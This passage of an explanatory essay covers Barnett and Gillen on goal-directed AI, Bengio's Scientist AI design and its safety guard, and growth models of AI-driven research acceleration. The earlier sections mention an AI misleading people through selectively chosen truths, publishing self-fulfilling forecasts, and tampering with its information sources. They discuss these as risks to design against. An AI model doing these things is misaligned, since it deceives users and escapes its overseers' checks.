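where I is mutual information, the amount that learning one thing tells an observer about another, and ε is a very small number. The vertical bar means that the observer already knows s. If the observer knows that every patient's tumour has disappeared, learning which experiments the AI ran says almost nothing more about whether it succeeded.

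A rule such as "never experiment on patients without their consent" works the other way round. If c is whether the AI kept the rule and s₀ is the early state of the world, then

I(s; c | a, s₀) ≤ ε

because an observer who knows what the AI did, and in what circumstances, learns almost nothing more from how things turned out. An AI can have both goals and rules. Barnett and Gillen's worry is that simple rules have loopholes. An AI that may not say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which true things to tell them. They also think that training an AI on its behaviour leaves its goals very imprecise, for much the same reason as Cotra.

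An AI that pursues a result isn't necessarily dangerous. AlphaZero pursues checkmate through every obstacle its opponent creates, but it has never tried to do anything about the world outside the board. Barnett and Gillen would say that an AI couldn't pursue a cure for cancer in the same contained way, because scientific research isn't confined like a game. In one of their examples, a designer of a fusion rocket has to test the steel, and may have to renegotiate with the supplier or find another. An AI that can do this has to understand people and get what it needs from them.

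Their argument is fairly convincing for an AI that runs a whole project. Kirgis and colleagues' agents gave up early and produced poor research, as one would expect if persistence towards a result is part of doing science, though two agents are very little evidence. The argument is weaker for an AI that does only some of the work, because the people working with it can supply the persistence.

### A scientist that only predicts

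Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, wants to build an AI he calls Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing any goals. Despite the similar name, it is nearly the opposite of Cotra's scientist model.

Bengio and colleagues base the 2025 design on three ingredients of agency: intelligence, the ability to affect the world, and preferences for some outcomes over others. They want to keep the intelligence, restrict the ability to act, and remove the preferences. The system has a world model, which proposes theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which uses those theories to work out how likely an answer is.

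Suppose the plants in a greenhouse are wilting, and the world model gives a 60% probability to a fungus and 40% to a lack of iron. If the cause is a fungus, plants treated with iron will recover 10% of the time, and if it is a lack of iron, 80% of the time. The inference machine would put the chance of recovery with iron treatment at 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8, or 38%. If the treated plants recover, the probability that they lacked iron rises from 40% to 0.32 ÷ 0.38, or about 84%. This is Bayesian reasoning, which gives every theory a probability and changes it only in response to evidence. Doing this exactly for all of science would take an impossible amount of computing, so a neural network would have to approximate it.

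Scientist AI differs most from a language model in how it treats text. If the data include the sentence "this fertiliser cures wilting", a language model learns to write sentences like it. Scientist AI would record only that somebody wrote the sentence, and would treat the truth of the claim as unknown. The person might have written it because the fertiliser works, or because they sell it.

Training would also never depend on what happened after people used a prediction, a property that Bengio and colleagues (2026) call consequence invariance. If developers rewarded a system for election forecasts that came true after publication, it might learn to publish self-fulfilling forecasts. Training only on a fixed set of data would not reward this behavior.

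A separate program would decide whether to release each answer. It would use the predictor to estimate the odds of various harms if the answer were released and if it were withheld, and would withhold the answer if releasing it multiplied the odds of some harm by more than a set limit. For example, raising the chance of a harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would multiply its odds by about ten.

The 2026 paper argues that training is very unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. To get a harmful plan past the check, a predictor would have to underestimate the danger in its answers to many related questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous predictors are rare among all the possible ones and that nothing in the training favours them, and they prove their result under those conditions. The proof does not assume that errors are independent. A neural network's errors often share a cause,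 so treating 50 wrong answers, each with a one in ten chance, as independent would give a probability that is far too low, 1 in 10⁵⁰.

The proof's value depends on whether anyone can build a system that meets its conditions. The paper specifies what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but gives no finished method for it. The safety argument also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. It measures danger by what one could reasonably predict from the data, so it would miss a hazard that the data do not reveal.

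### Whether choosing an experiment is acting

A scientist has to run new experiments as well as explain old ones, and choosing an experiment looks a lot like acting on the world. Bengio and colleagues reply that the choice can follow from the system's predictions. The best experiment is the one expected to reduce uncertainty about the theories the most. In the greenhouse example, the uncertainty about whether fungus or a lack of iron is making the plants wilt is 0.97 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Treating the plants with iron would leave 0.58 bits on average, a reduction of 0.39 bits. If untreated plants would keep wilting under both theories, watching them for another week would not reduce the uncertainty.

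There are too many possible experiments to compare them all, so Bengio and colleagues would train another network to propose experiments, suggesting more informative ones more often. It would learn from outcomes simulated by Scientist AI rather than from real experiments. A safety check would reject dangerous proposals, and people would carry out or simulate the rest.

One can object that the network that proposes experiments reintroduces a goal, since it favours information over ignorance. Bengio and colleagues recognise part of this danger, that a system seeking information might tamper with its sources, and suggest defining experiments so as to exclude tampering. They also concede that even a machine that only answers questions influences the world through the people who listen to it, and that asking it for plans could bring back some of the risks of agents.

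A preference for information about wilting plants is still much narrower than a drive to cure cancer by whatever route works, but it is also less useful. An experiment on malaria and one on the colour of greenhouse paint may be equally informative, so people would have to say which question mattered. The calculation can also compare only the theories the system has generated. In Molecule.one's first round of chemistry, nobody had predicted that two of the ingredients would react badly, and a calculation based on the theories then available would presumably have missed it too.

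If people choose the questions and carry out the experiments, Scientist AI is not PASTA, however much it helps them. Connecting it to a self-driving laboratory would remove that limit, but its outputs would then lead to actions, and the results would come back to it as new data. Bengio and colleagues say that somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by feeding it the results of its actions while asking it how to reach some goal. Barnett and Gillen's claim therefore still holds, since Scientist AI avoids having goals partly by leaving some of the project to people.

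### LawZero's progress

Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build the system. The non-profit began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026 the Canadian and German governments gave it another 300 million Canadian dollars for more researchers and computing, BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* reports. LawZero also plans an office in Berlin.

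Its main published result so far is the mathematical safety case. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announces that work, proposes experiments to test the assumptions but reports no trained system that meets them. The nearer-term use is as a guard that checks what other companies' agents are about to do. The 2025 plan was to start by adapting an existing language model for this, which would be quicker than training a Scientist AI from scratch but give weaker assurances.

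LawZero also expects the system to help researchers by suggesting hypotheses, and is now working on versions that can act. The safety case does not cover larger agents built on top of the predictor, so LawZero will need a further argument for any version that does research by itself.

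## Growth when researchers can be copied

Karnofsky's argument for PASTA assumes that a workforce of copyable researchers could grow faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists describe this race with an idea production function, an equation that links the rate of technological progress to research effort and existing knowledge. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses this version:

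growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, which for a whole economy usually means total factor productivity. S is research effort, roughly the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are, and α is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly the rate of progress depends on the number of researchers. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, researchers duplicate more of one another's work as their number grows, which economists call stepping on toes. With λ at 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times as fast.

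The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 3, each time technology doubles, the same researchers produce an eighth as much growth as before.

Copying researchers might raise or lower λ. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a study that attributes about half of the apparent toe-stepping to later recruits being less able, because the most talented people became researchers first. The millionth copy of an AI is as good as the first, so λ might be closer to 1 for AI than for people. But copies may think alike. The 936 agents that chose their own research topics clustered around minor variations on the same tests, and such duplication would lower λ. It is not clear which effect would be larger.

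### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known estimates of β come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. By their measure, the effective number of researchers has grown roughly twentyfold since 1930, while technology has advanced at about the same rate. Research productivity, or progress per unit of effort, has therefore fallen to about a twentieth of what it was. They found the same general pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For the whole economy, they estimate β at 3.1 if λ is 1, and at 2.4 if λ is 0.75, because crowding then explains part of the decline.

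Suppose λ is 1 and β is 3. If research effort grows by 4% a year, technology growth settles at 4% ÷ 3, or about 1.3% a year, because at that rate the extra researchers exactly make up for ideas getting harder to find.

A single jump in research effort, however large, brings some progress forward, but its effect on growth fades. Suppose AI makes research effort ten times as large overnight, after which it stays constant. Growth jumps to 13.3% a year, but every advance makes the next one harder. With these values, A³ starts at 1 and rises by 0.4 each year. After ten years it is 5, so technology is about 1.7 times its original level, which would have taken about 40 years at the old rate. By then growth has already fallen to about 2.7%, and 22.5 years after the jump it is back to 1.3% and still falling. If human research effort had continued to grow by 4% a year, it would have become ten times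 as large within 60 years anyway.

### Closing the loop

With PASTA, the jump need not be the end of it, because better technology could supply more research effort. Suppose effort rises with A to the power k, so that technology 1% better brings about k% more effort. The equation then becomes:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λk − β)

Growth accelerates only if λk is greater than β. The table keeps λ at 1 and β at 3, and starts with growth of 1.33% a year.

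| k | First doubling of technology | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75 years | 150 years | 300 years |
| 3 | 52 years | 52 years | 52 years |
| 4 | 37.5 years | 19 years | 9 years |

When k is 2, better technology brings in more researchers, but too few to keep up with the harder ideas. When k is 4, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 75 years. Mathematicians call this a singularity. Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he explains that such a curve may describe progress well for a while, until progress meets a limit that the equation leaves out.

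*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) studies an economy in which machines completely take over the production of ideas, so research effort depends on the stock of machines instead of the number of people. If that stock grows in proportion to technology, k is 1, and with λ also at 1 the equation gives a singularity whenever β is below 1. Bloom and his co-authors put β at 3.1. By their estimate, fully automating research would not cause a singularity if research effort only kept pace with technology.

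Aghion and colleagues also considered what happens if machines produce all goods, including more machines. Output is then technology multiplied by the number of machines, and the economy reinvests part of it. If technology doubles, each machine produces twice as much, and the number of machines grows about twice as fast from then on. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) similarly finds that the standard models in which ideas get harder to find generally produce explosive growth once output can buy more labour, as it could if AI were a flexible substitute for workers.

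This second loop can overcome even a β of 3, but only if machines run the mines and factories as well as the research. The same mechanism explains Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating production matters more for growth than automating research.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort the world would need to make a century's technological progress in ten years. They set λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. To make progress ten times as fast, effort must first rise about 21.5 times because of toe-stepping. It must then grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate, because ideas get harder to find. Ten years of that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of roughly 600 times. If effort rises smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double about once a year.

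By their figures, AI research effort was on course to grow much faster than that. In early 2025, the computing needed to run a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing available for running models was growing 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends could support 25 times as many AI researchers each year. Even in their conservative scenario, effort grows fivefold a year for a decade after AI matches the research effort of all humanity. That is a ten-million-fold increase, which under the equation corresponds to more than 300 years of progress.

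This estimate's weakness is that it extrapolates far beyond the data. Bloom and his co-authors observed a twentyfold rise in research effort, and nobody knows whether the same equation holds for a ten-million-fold rise. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse test an alternative in which growth rises only with the logarithm of research effort, because researchers run out of useful things to do in parallel. Growth then reaches 19.6% a year, above the 15% needed for a tenfold speed-up. This version leaves out the fact that new ideas get harder to find, and they concede that including it makes the case less clear.

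The estimate also counts only thinking, although much of science has to wait for physical tests. They reply that progress is an average over many fields, so large advances in mathematics, computer science and simulation could add up to a century's worth of progress even if medicine stood still. That may be true by their measure, but such a century would be very different from the last one, whose advances, by their own list, include penicillin and nuclear power, both of which depended on physical experiments.

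### A loop made of software

AI research will probably be automated first. Karnofsky's loop, which *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also describes, could be much shorter in AI research than in the wider economy, because the same chips can run more copies of a more efficient program.

Eth and Davidson (2025) make the main case that such a loop could keep accelerating with no new hardware in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They imagine that AI can do everything in AI research while computing power stays fixed. Progress then has to come from software, by which they mean better algorithms, training methods and data, and the tools built around a model. They expect developers to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones,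 so progress would speed up at once.

Whether it would keep speeding up depends on the same condition as before. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many researchers, so k is 1. Growth therefore accelerates if λ ÷ β is greater than 1. Eth and Davidson call this ratio r, the return to software research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

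Most technologies that help to improve themselves fall far below 1. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier. It presumably saved Xerox's own engineers some trips to the library, which helped them design the next photocopier a little sooner, but this feedback was too weak to cause explosive growth.

One can estimate r by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's finding that the computing needed to run image-recognition programs at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. If research effort had doubled every 30 months over the same period, r would be 2. From evidence in several fields, they conclude that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown. On that basis, the first AI systems able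 to automate AI research might produce dramatically better ones within months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares the published estimates and adds a new one. The figure for the whole economy, from estimates by Bloom et al., is included for contrast.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy | 0.3 | |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
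| Computer vision, one estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, another | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Several fields (Eth and Davidson) | | 1–4 |
| Cost of running recent models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Software research has evidently had much higher returns than research in general, so an explosion can look possible for AI even if it looks out of reach for the economy. But most of these ranges include values below 1, where the loop slows down. MacAskill and Moorhouse, relying on other work from Forethought, estimate a roughly even chance of an accelerating software loop.

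Eth and Davidson also discuss two physical obstacles. A fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each new model can take months. They think better algorithms could gradually speed up both experiments and training runs.

Ord shows why the length of a training run matters so much. If each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and takes six months to build, ten generations raise capability about a thousandfold in five years. That would be alarming, but it is ordinary exponential growth. If each improvement were larger than the one before, growth would be faster than exponential, though capability would still be finite on every date. A singularity requires the generations to get shorter, taking six months, then three, then six weeks, and so on, so that infinitely many fit into a year. This shortening is implicit in the usual equations, which treat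 improvement as continuous. Ord expects explosive progress to end when developers can no longer shorten the cycle.

### Chips and money

Better AI could also help design better chips and raise the revenue that pays for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the economy as a network in which progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive. In the model, growth explodes if the combined feedback between fields outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

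Growth in two fields can accelerate when they improve each other, even if it would slow down in each field alone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1% improvement in software raises the amount of progress made each year by 0.8% in software and 0.5% in chips, while a 1% improvement in chips raises it by 0.4% in software and 0.3% in chips. Alone, each field's percentage growth rate would fall, because a 1% improvement in its technology raises its yearly progress by less than 1%.

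But if software improves by 3% and chips by 2%, yearly progress in software rises by 0.8 × 3 + 0.4 × 2, or 3.2%, and yearly progress in chips by 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 2, or 2.1%. In both fields, progress has risen by a larger percentage than the technology, so growth accelerates. For larger networks, economists put all these effects in a table, or matrix, and calculate its dominant eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the fields reinforce one another. It has to be more than 1 for growth to accelerate, and here it is about 1.06.

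In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and just 5% of research in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. Tasks that still need people do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. The simulation assumes the hardest step, the full automation of software research, and does not estimate when that might happen.

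### Cheaper researchers and better ones

In most of these models, A measures how efficiently AI uses computing power. Ord points out that the models therefore describe an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, since the researchers become more numerous but not cleverer. He regards this as something of a lower bound, because developers could also use the research to make AI more intelligent.

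Tadepalli objects to treating the number of researchers as a substitute for their ability at all. The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of improvement. Greater capability lets AI do a larger share of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets each chip do more work on the tasks AI can already do.

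A software explosion requires AI to do more tasks and to use less compute for each one. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it cannot do still limit overall progress. Greater capability alone would leave developers spreading the same chips over more tasks, without gaining any more researchers. Whether progress accelerates therefore depends on the slower of the two improvements.

Tadepalli estimates that the computing AI needs to do the same work has fallen by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while staff at leading laboratories have grown by a factor of about 2.4. On a logarithmic scale, this gives a return of 1.07 for efficiency, barely above the threshold.

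The return for capability is much higher, at 3.45. It comes from METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete. Tadepalli combines these with the spread of task lengths in METR's test set and estimates that each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the research work that people still do.

The capability figure deserves less trust than the efficiency figure. It depends on the assumptions that a task's length determines whether AI can do it and that METR's 96 tasks resemble AI research as a whole. If AI lacks judgement, as Kirgis and colleagues' tests suggest, a trend in task length may overstate how much research it can take over.

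To allow for errors in the inputs, Tadepalli ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible values, and an explosion occurred in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs and on the model being right. In 80% of the runs, efficiency was the weaker of the two. This suggests that even very capable AI researchers might not set off an explosion if they remained expensive to run.

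### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues ask whether AI already helps its developers enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for models.

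Their calculation starts with a one-point gain on the index, which makes AI research more productive by some percentage. They take the return to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. Algorithms therefore eventually become more efficient by about the same percentage. Each 1% gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index. The loop sustains itself only if the original point leads to at least one more, which means it must raise research productivity by about 15%.

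Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9%. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. At that rate, each point gained leads to only a little over half a point more, so the loop amplifies progress from other sources, such as new chips, but cannot keep going without them.

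The true figure could easily be lower, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's estimate is very likely too high, and because people's work is only one input to research. But 9% is an average, and they believe each point now adds more than it used to. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold.

The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold, as another estimate they cite suggests, and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the same 9% would be enough to make the loop self-sustaining. Their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining best fits the available figures, but changing a single input can reverse it.

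An acceleration might also be confined to a narrow range of abilities. Improving algorithms requires skills such as writing faster code, and a program can often check the result. AI could become extraordinarily good at this without getting much better at work that is harder to check, and Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow kind of acceleration is more likely in the near term. This matters for PASTA because an explosion in AI research would lead to automated chemistry or medicine only if some of the improvements carried over to those fields. Cotra assumes that some will, since she expects automated AI research to produce AI that learns other skills quickly.

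Some accelerations would be short. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper but cannot improve the other. The total cost falls by only about half. Progress would speed up, then stall until AI could help with the other process too.

### The numbers that are missing

Past data do not clearly separate λ from β, because crowding and harder ideas both make research less productive. This matters less for the software loop, since the condition depends only on the ratio λ/β. If progress has been steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.

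Neither growth rate is well known. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from about threefold to tenfold a year, and they cover different parts of model development. Tadepalli finds that knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Tadepalli estimates a return close to 1, as do Cunningham and colleagues, but the two estimates draw on some of the same research into algorithms and staff numbers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

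Research effort used to be easier to measure because it consisted mostly of people and experiments. AI companies now also use computing power to run AI researchers, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort has been growing much faster than the number of staff, without a matching speedup in algorithmic progress, the return to research is lower than these estimates suggest.

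The least understood quantity is how much more research a more capable AI makes possible. Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no evidence on this in a form their model can use, so they had to work backwards from the staff's impressions. They want randomised trials that measure how much researchers gain from a better AI. AI companies could also publish what they spend on staff, experiments and running AI for research.

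Even good data about the past might be misleading, because people did most of the research behind it. They have already made some of the easiest improvements, such as removing duplicated text from training data, and nobody can make those again.

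## Why a few tasks left to people can limit the gain

Most models of a software explosion start at the point where AI can do every task in AI research. Before then, people still do some of the tasks, and the machines may be idle much of the time until people finish them. Economists call a task that holds up the rest a bottleneck or a weak link. They also speak of the O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, an accident that better engines would not have prevented. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) uses the accident to illustrate the idea.

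Two economists named Jones have worked out much of what this means for AI. Benjamin Jones studies a single research budget, and Charles Jones studies the whole economy. They also wrote the 2018 growth paper together with Aghion.

### A laboratory with a fixed budget

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that must do many tasks and pays for either machines or people to do each one. The laboratory's rate of progress depends mainly on three quantities.

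The share of tasks that machines do is γ (gamma). The cost advantage of machines is C, so if C is 100, a dollar spent on machines buys 100 times as much work on a task as a dollar spent on people. θ (theta) measures how well extra work on one task can make up for a shortage of another. If θ were 1, a laboratory could make up for having no experiments by reading more papers. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, which makes every task essential. The further θ falls below zero, the more the slowest task limits overall progress.

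For a given level of technology, his equation for the rate of progress is:

rate of progress = constant × D ÷ [γ(μ/M)^b + (1 − γ)(w/H)^b]^(1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

D is the budget. A unit of work costs μ/M when a machine does it (the machine's price divided by its productivity) and w/H when a person does it (the wage divided by the person's productivity). The formula's denominator is a kind of average cost.

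If people do everything, γ is 0 and the average cost is simply w/H. Dividing the general case by this one cancels the budget and the constant. Since C is w/H divided by μ/M, the speed-up over all-human research is:

speed-up = [γ × C^(θ/(1−θ)) + 1 − γ]^((1−θ)/θ)

When θ is −1, this becomes 1 ÷ (γ/√C + 1 − γ)². If C is 100 and machines do half the tasks, the sum in brackets is 0.05 + 0.5, or 0.55, and research goes 3.3 times as fast as it would with people alone. If machines do 90% of the tasks, the sum is 0.09 + 0.1, or 0.19, and research goes 28 times as fast. When no substitution is possible, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (γ/C + 1 − γ), and the speed-ups in the same two cases are 2.0 times and 9.2 times.

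| Share of tasks machines do | θ = −1, C = 100 | θ = −1, infinitely good machines | No substitution, C = 100 | No substitution, infinitely good machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 | 4 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 28 | 100 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 84 | 10,000 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 100 | No limit | 100 | No limit |

### Why the last tasks matter most

These ceilings follow from how the laboratory divides its budget. If it can't substitute one task for another, it needs every task in fixed proportion. When machines do 90% of the tasks at a hundredth of the cost, the laboratory can spend about 92% of its money on people doing the other 10%. It used to spend 10% on those tasks, so it can now do 9.2 times as much of them, and of every other task too. Even if the machines were free, it could spend at most 100% of its budget on people, which is 10 times the original share, so the speed-up could never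 exceed 10.

At that point, improving the machines further adds almost nothing, and the laboratory gains much more by handing over more tasks. Halving the people's share to 5% doubles the ceiling, from 10 to 20. With θ at −1, the same change quadruples the ceiling, from 100 to 400.

Under full automation, no human task remains to limit the speed-up, so it equals C whatever the value of θ. How much it matters to automate the last few tasks depends on how good the machines are. With C at 100 and θ at −1, going from 99% to 100% automation raises the speed-up only from 84 to 100. But if the machines are 10,000 times as cost-effective as people and no substitution is possible, the same step raises the speed-up from 99 to 10,000. The gain from PASTA can therefore depend heavily on whether "essentially" in Karnofsky's definition leaves a few tasks to people.

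The calculation generously assumes that people are equally productive at every task, so that a programmer whose work a machine takes over can immediately design a clinical trial or repair a microscope. If retraining takes years, the gain will arrive more slowly.

It also compares the machines with a laboratory that has none, whereas real laboratories already have computers and centrifuges. Jones therefore makes a second set of calculations from present-day spending, about a third of which goes on things other than labour. With θ at −1, infinite improvement in these non-labour inputs would make research only 2.25 times as fast. If AI could do only half of their work, because the rest needs things like buildings and particle accelerators, the figure would fall to 1.44. If infinitely good machines also did a quarter of the tasks people do now, research would be 4 times as fast, and if they did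 90%, 225 times as fast. These initial speed-ups would shrink as ideas got harder to find.

Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. With θ at −1, machines would have to take over about half of today's human research tasks to do that, however capable they were. He applies this to the millions of very fast, very able AIs that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". If computers alone could not do more than half of the human tasks, these AIs would not speed progress up tenfold. PASTA, by definition, would have to cover the physical tasks too.

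It is less certain how strict the bottlenecks are in practice. Jones cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. θ was below zero in every field, with a median of about −1. But those estimates come from differences between the people on research teams, and machines may combine with people differently.

He also points out that his computer needs a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast. This suggests that the remaining tasks limit the gain, but how strongly depends on how much of economic research is inverting matrices. If θ were 0, as in the milder model in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), the speed-up would be C^γ and would have no ceiling. In that case, a machine a billion times as cost-effective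 as a person would make research about eight times as fast if it did 10% of the tasks, and economists would have noticed the change. If it did 1% of them, research would be only 23% faster, and economists might not have noticed.

A second bottleneck can appear outside the laboratory, because an economy needs many kinds of progress at once. If half its industries become a hundred times as productive and the others do not improve, the whole economy becomes just under twice as productive under a harmonic average (θ = −1).

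### Seventy years of automation

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti look for weak links in the American economy's past before simulating its future. They treat production as a fixed set of essential tasks, and a firm gives a task to a machine once that is cheaper than paying a person. Their assumption about substitution corresponds to a θ of about −2.3, a stricter bottleneck than Benjamin Jones's −1.

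Jones and Tonetti had no existing record of which tasks firms had automated since 1950, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to construct one. For each industry, the tool listed essential tasks that people could in principle do, such as attaching tyres in a car factory, and estimated how far firms had automated each task in each decade. By this measure, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic", machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

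In their model, a firm gains nothing when it first replaces a person with a machine, because it switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, because the machine keeps improving, while a person would have improved little. They estimate that machines' productivity at their tasks has risen at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If firms had used machines only for the tasks they had already automated by 1950, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023, even with the machines improving just as fast.

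That figure depends heavily on its assumptions, and the paper is marked preliminary. The figure falls to 57% if substitution between tasks is harder than they assume. If ChatGPT overestimated the pace of automation by a factor of two, the machines' lead over people could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the method would no longer show that automation mattered much. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two gave six weeks before this version of the paper, put automation's share of past growth at "around half".

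Computing's share of business income is also evidence for weak links. Since 2000, computing power has grown enormously, but the share of American business income that goes to computers and related technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would presumably have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper.

When weak links strongly constrain output, even infinite productivity in some tasks raises the total only modestly. Software accounts for about 2% of the economy, and Jones and Tonetti calculate that infinitely productive software would raise total output by 2% at most for the values of θ discussed here. They use half of all paid work as a rough stand-in for everything people do at a computer. If AI did that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than a fifth, or by half with θ at −1.

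In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) concludes that the vast majority of weak links must be removed before growth accelerates. He adds that the dangers of AI could come sooner, because an attacker has to break only one link.

### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then run their model forward with two different rates of machine improvement.

| | Machines improve as they have across business | All machines improve as fast as in the computer industry |
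|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Growth later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | Infinite before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

Growth speeds up in both futures because automation also helps research, which restores the feedback loop between ideas and output. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, about 0.5% a year. In the slower future, though, nobody could tell for about 75 years whether the economy was heading for this slowdown or for complete automation, because growth would look the same in both cases.

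The model has no separate group of researchers. A fixed share of the economy's output goes into research, so the same mix of machines and people that produces cars and haircuts also produces ideas. Research therefore becomes automated exactly as fast as everything else. This matters a great deal for PASTA because many AI researchers expect AI to take over laboratories while people still cut hair, and the model cannot produce that outcome.

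### Whether past machines are a guide

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes the related criticism that the model has only one stock of ideas. An idea for a better AI therefore has the same effects as an idea for a better tractor, and AI cannot specifically speed up its own development. Innovation in the model also improves machines generally, whereas real firms would direct it at whatever was holding them back. Coey suggests adding a category of digital workers whose number grows with investment, since growth in the model is limited mainly by human labour, which improves slowly. He concedes that proposing such additions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

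Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) accepts the model's structure but disputes its timetable. The model's data end between 2017 and 2023, before general-purpose AI could have had much effect on them. Past machines each did one job, so automating a thousand tasks took about a thousand inventions. If one system can learn most jobs, firms could automate the many remaining tasks in a few years. The blog expects robots that can do general physical work by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. A later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper, which the blog cites, has 13% in the fastest case.

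The objection about general-purpose AI is good, and data on combine harvesters aren't enough to rebut it. The support for the robot date is much weaker. That date relies partly on METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. METR measured the trend largely on programming, so applying it to rewiring old houses is a large extrapolation.

The list of tasks may also change. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, as when farmers tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox, and now with a satellite-guided tractor, but the soil still has to be tilled. In practice, people often redesign a process so that it needs less of whatever is scarce. For example, testing molecules in mixtures instead of one at a time reduces the number of laboratory tests. Today's laboratories developed when thinking was scarce, so estimates of θ from them may overstate how strict the bottlenecks would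 be in a laboratory where thinking is abundant.

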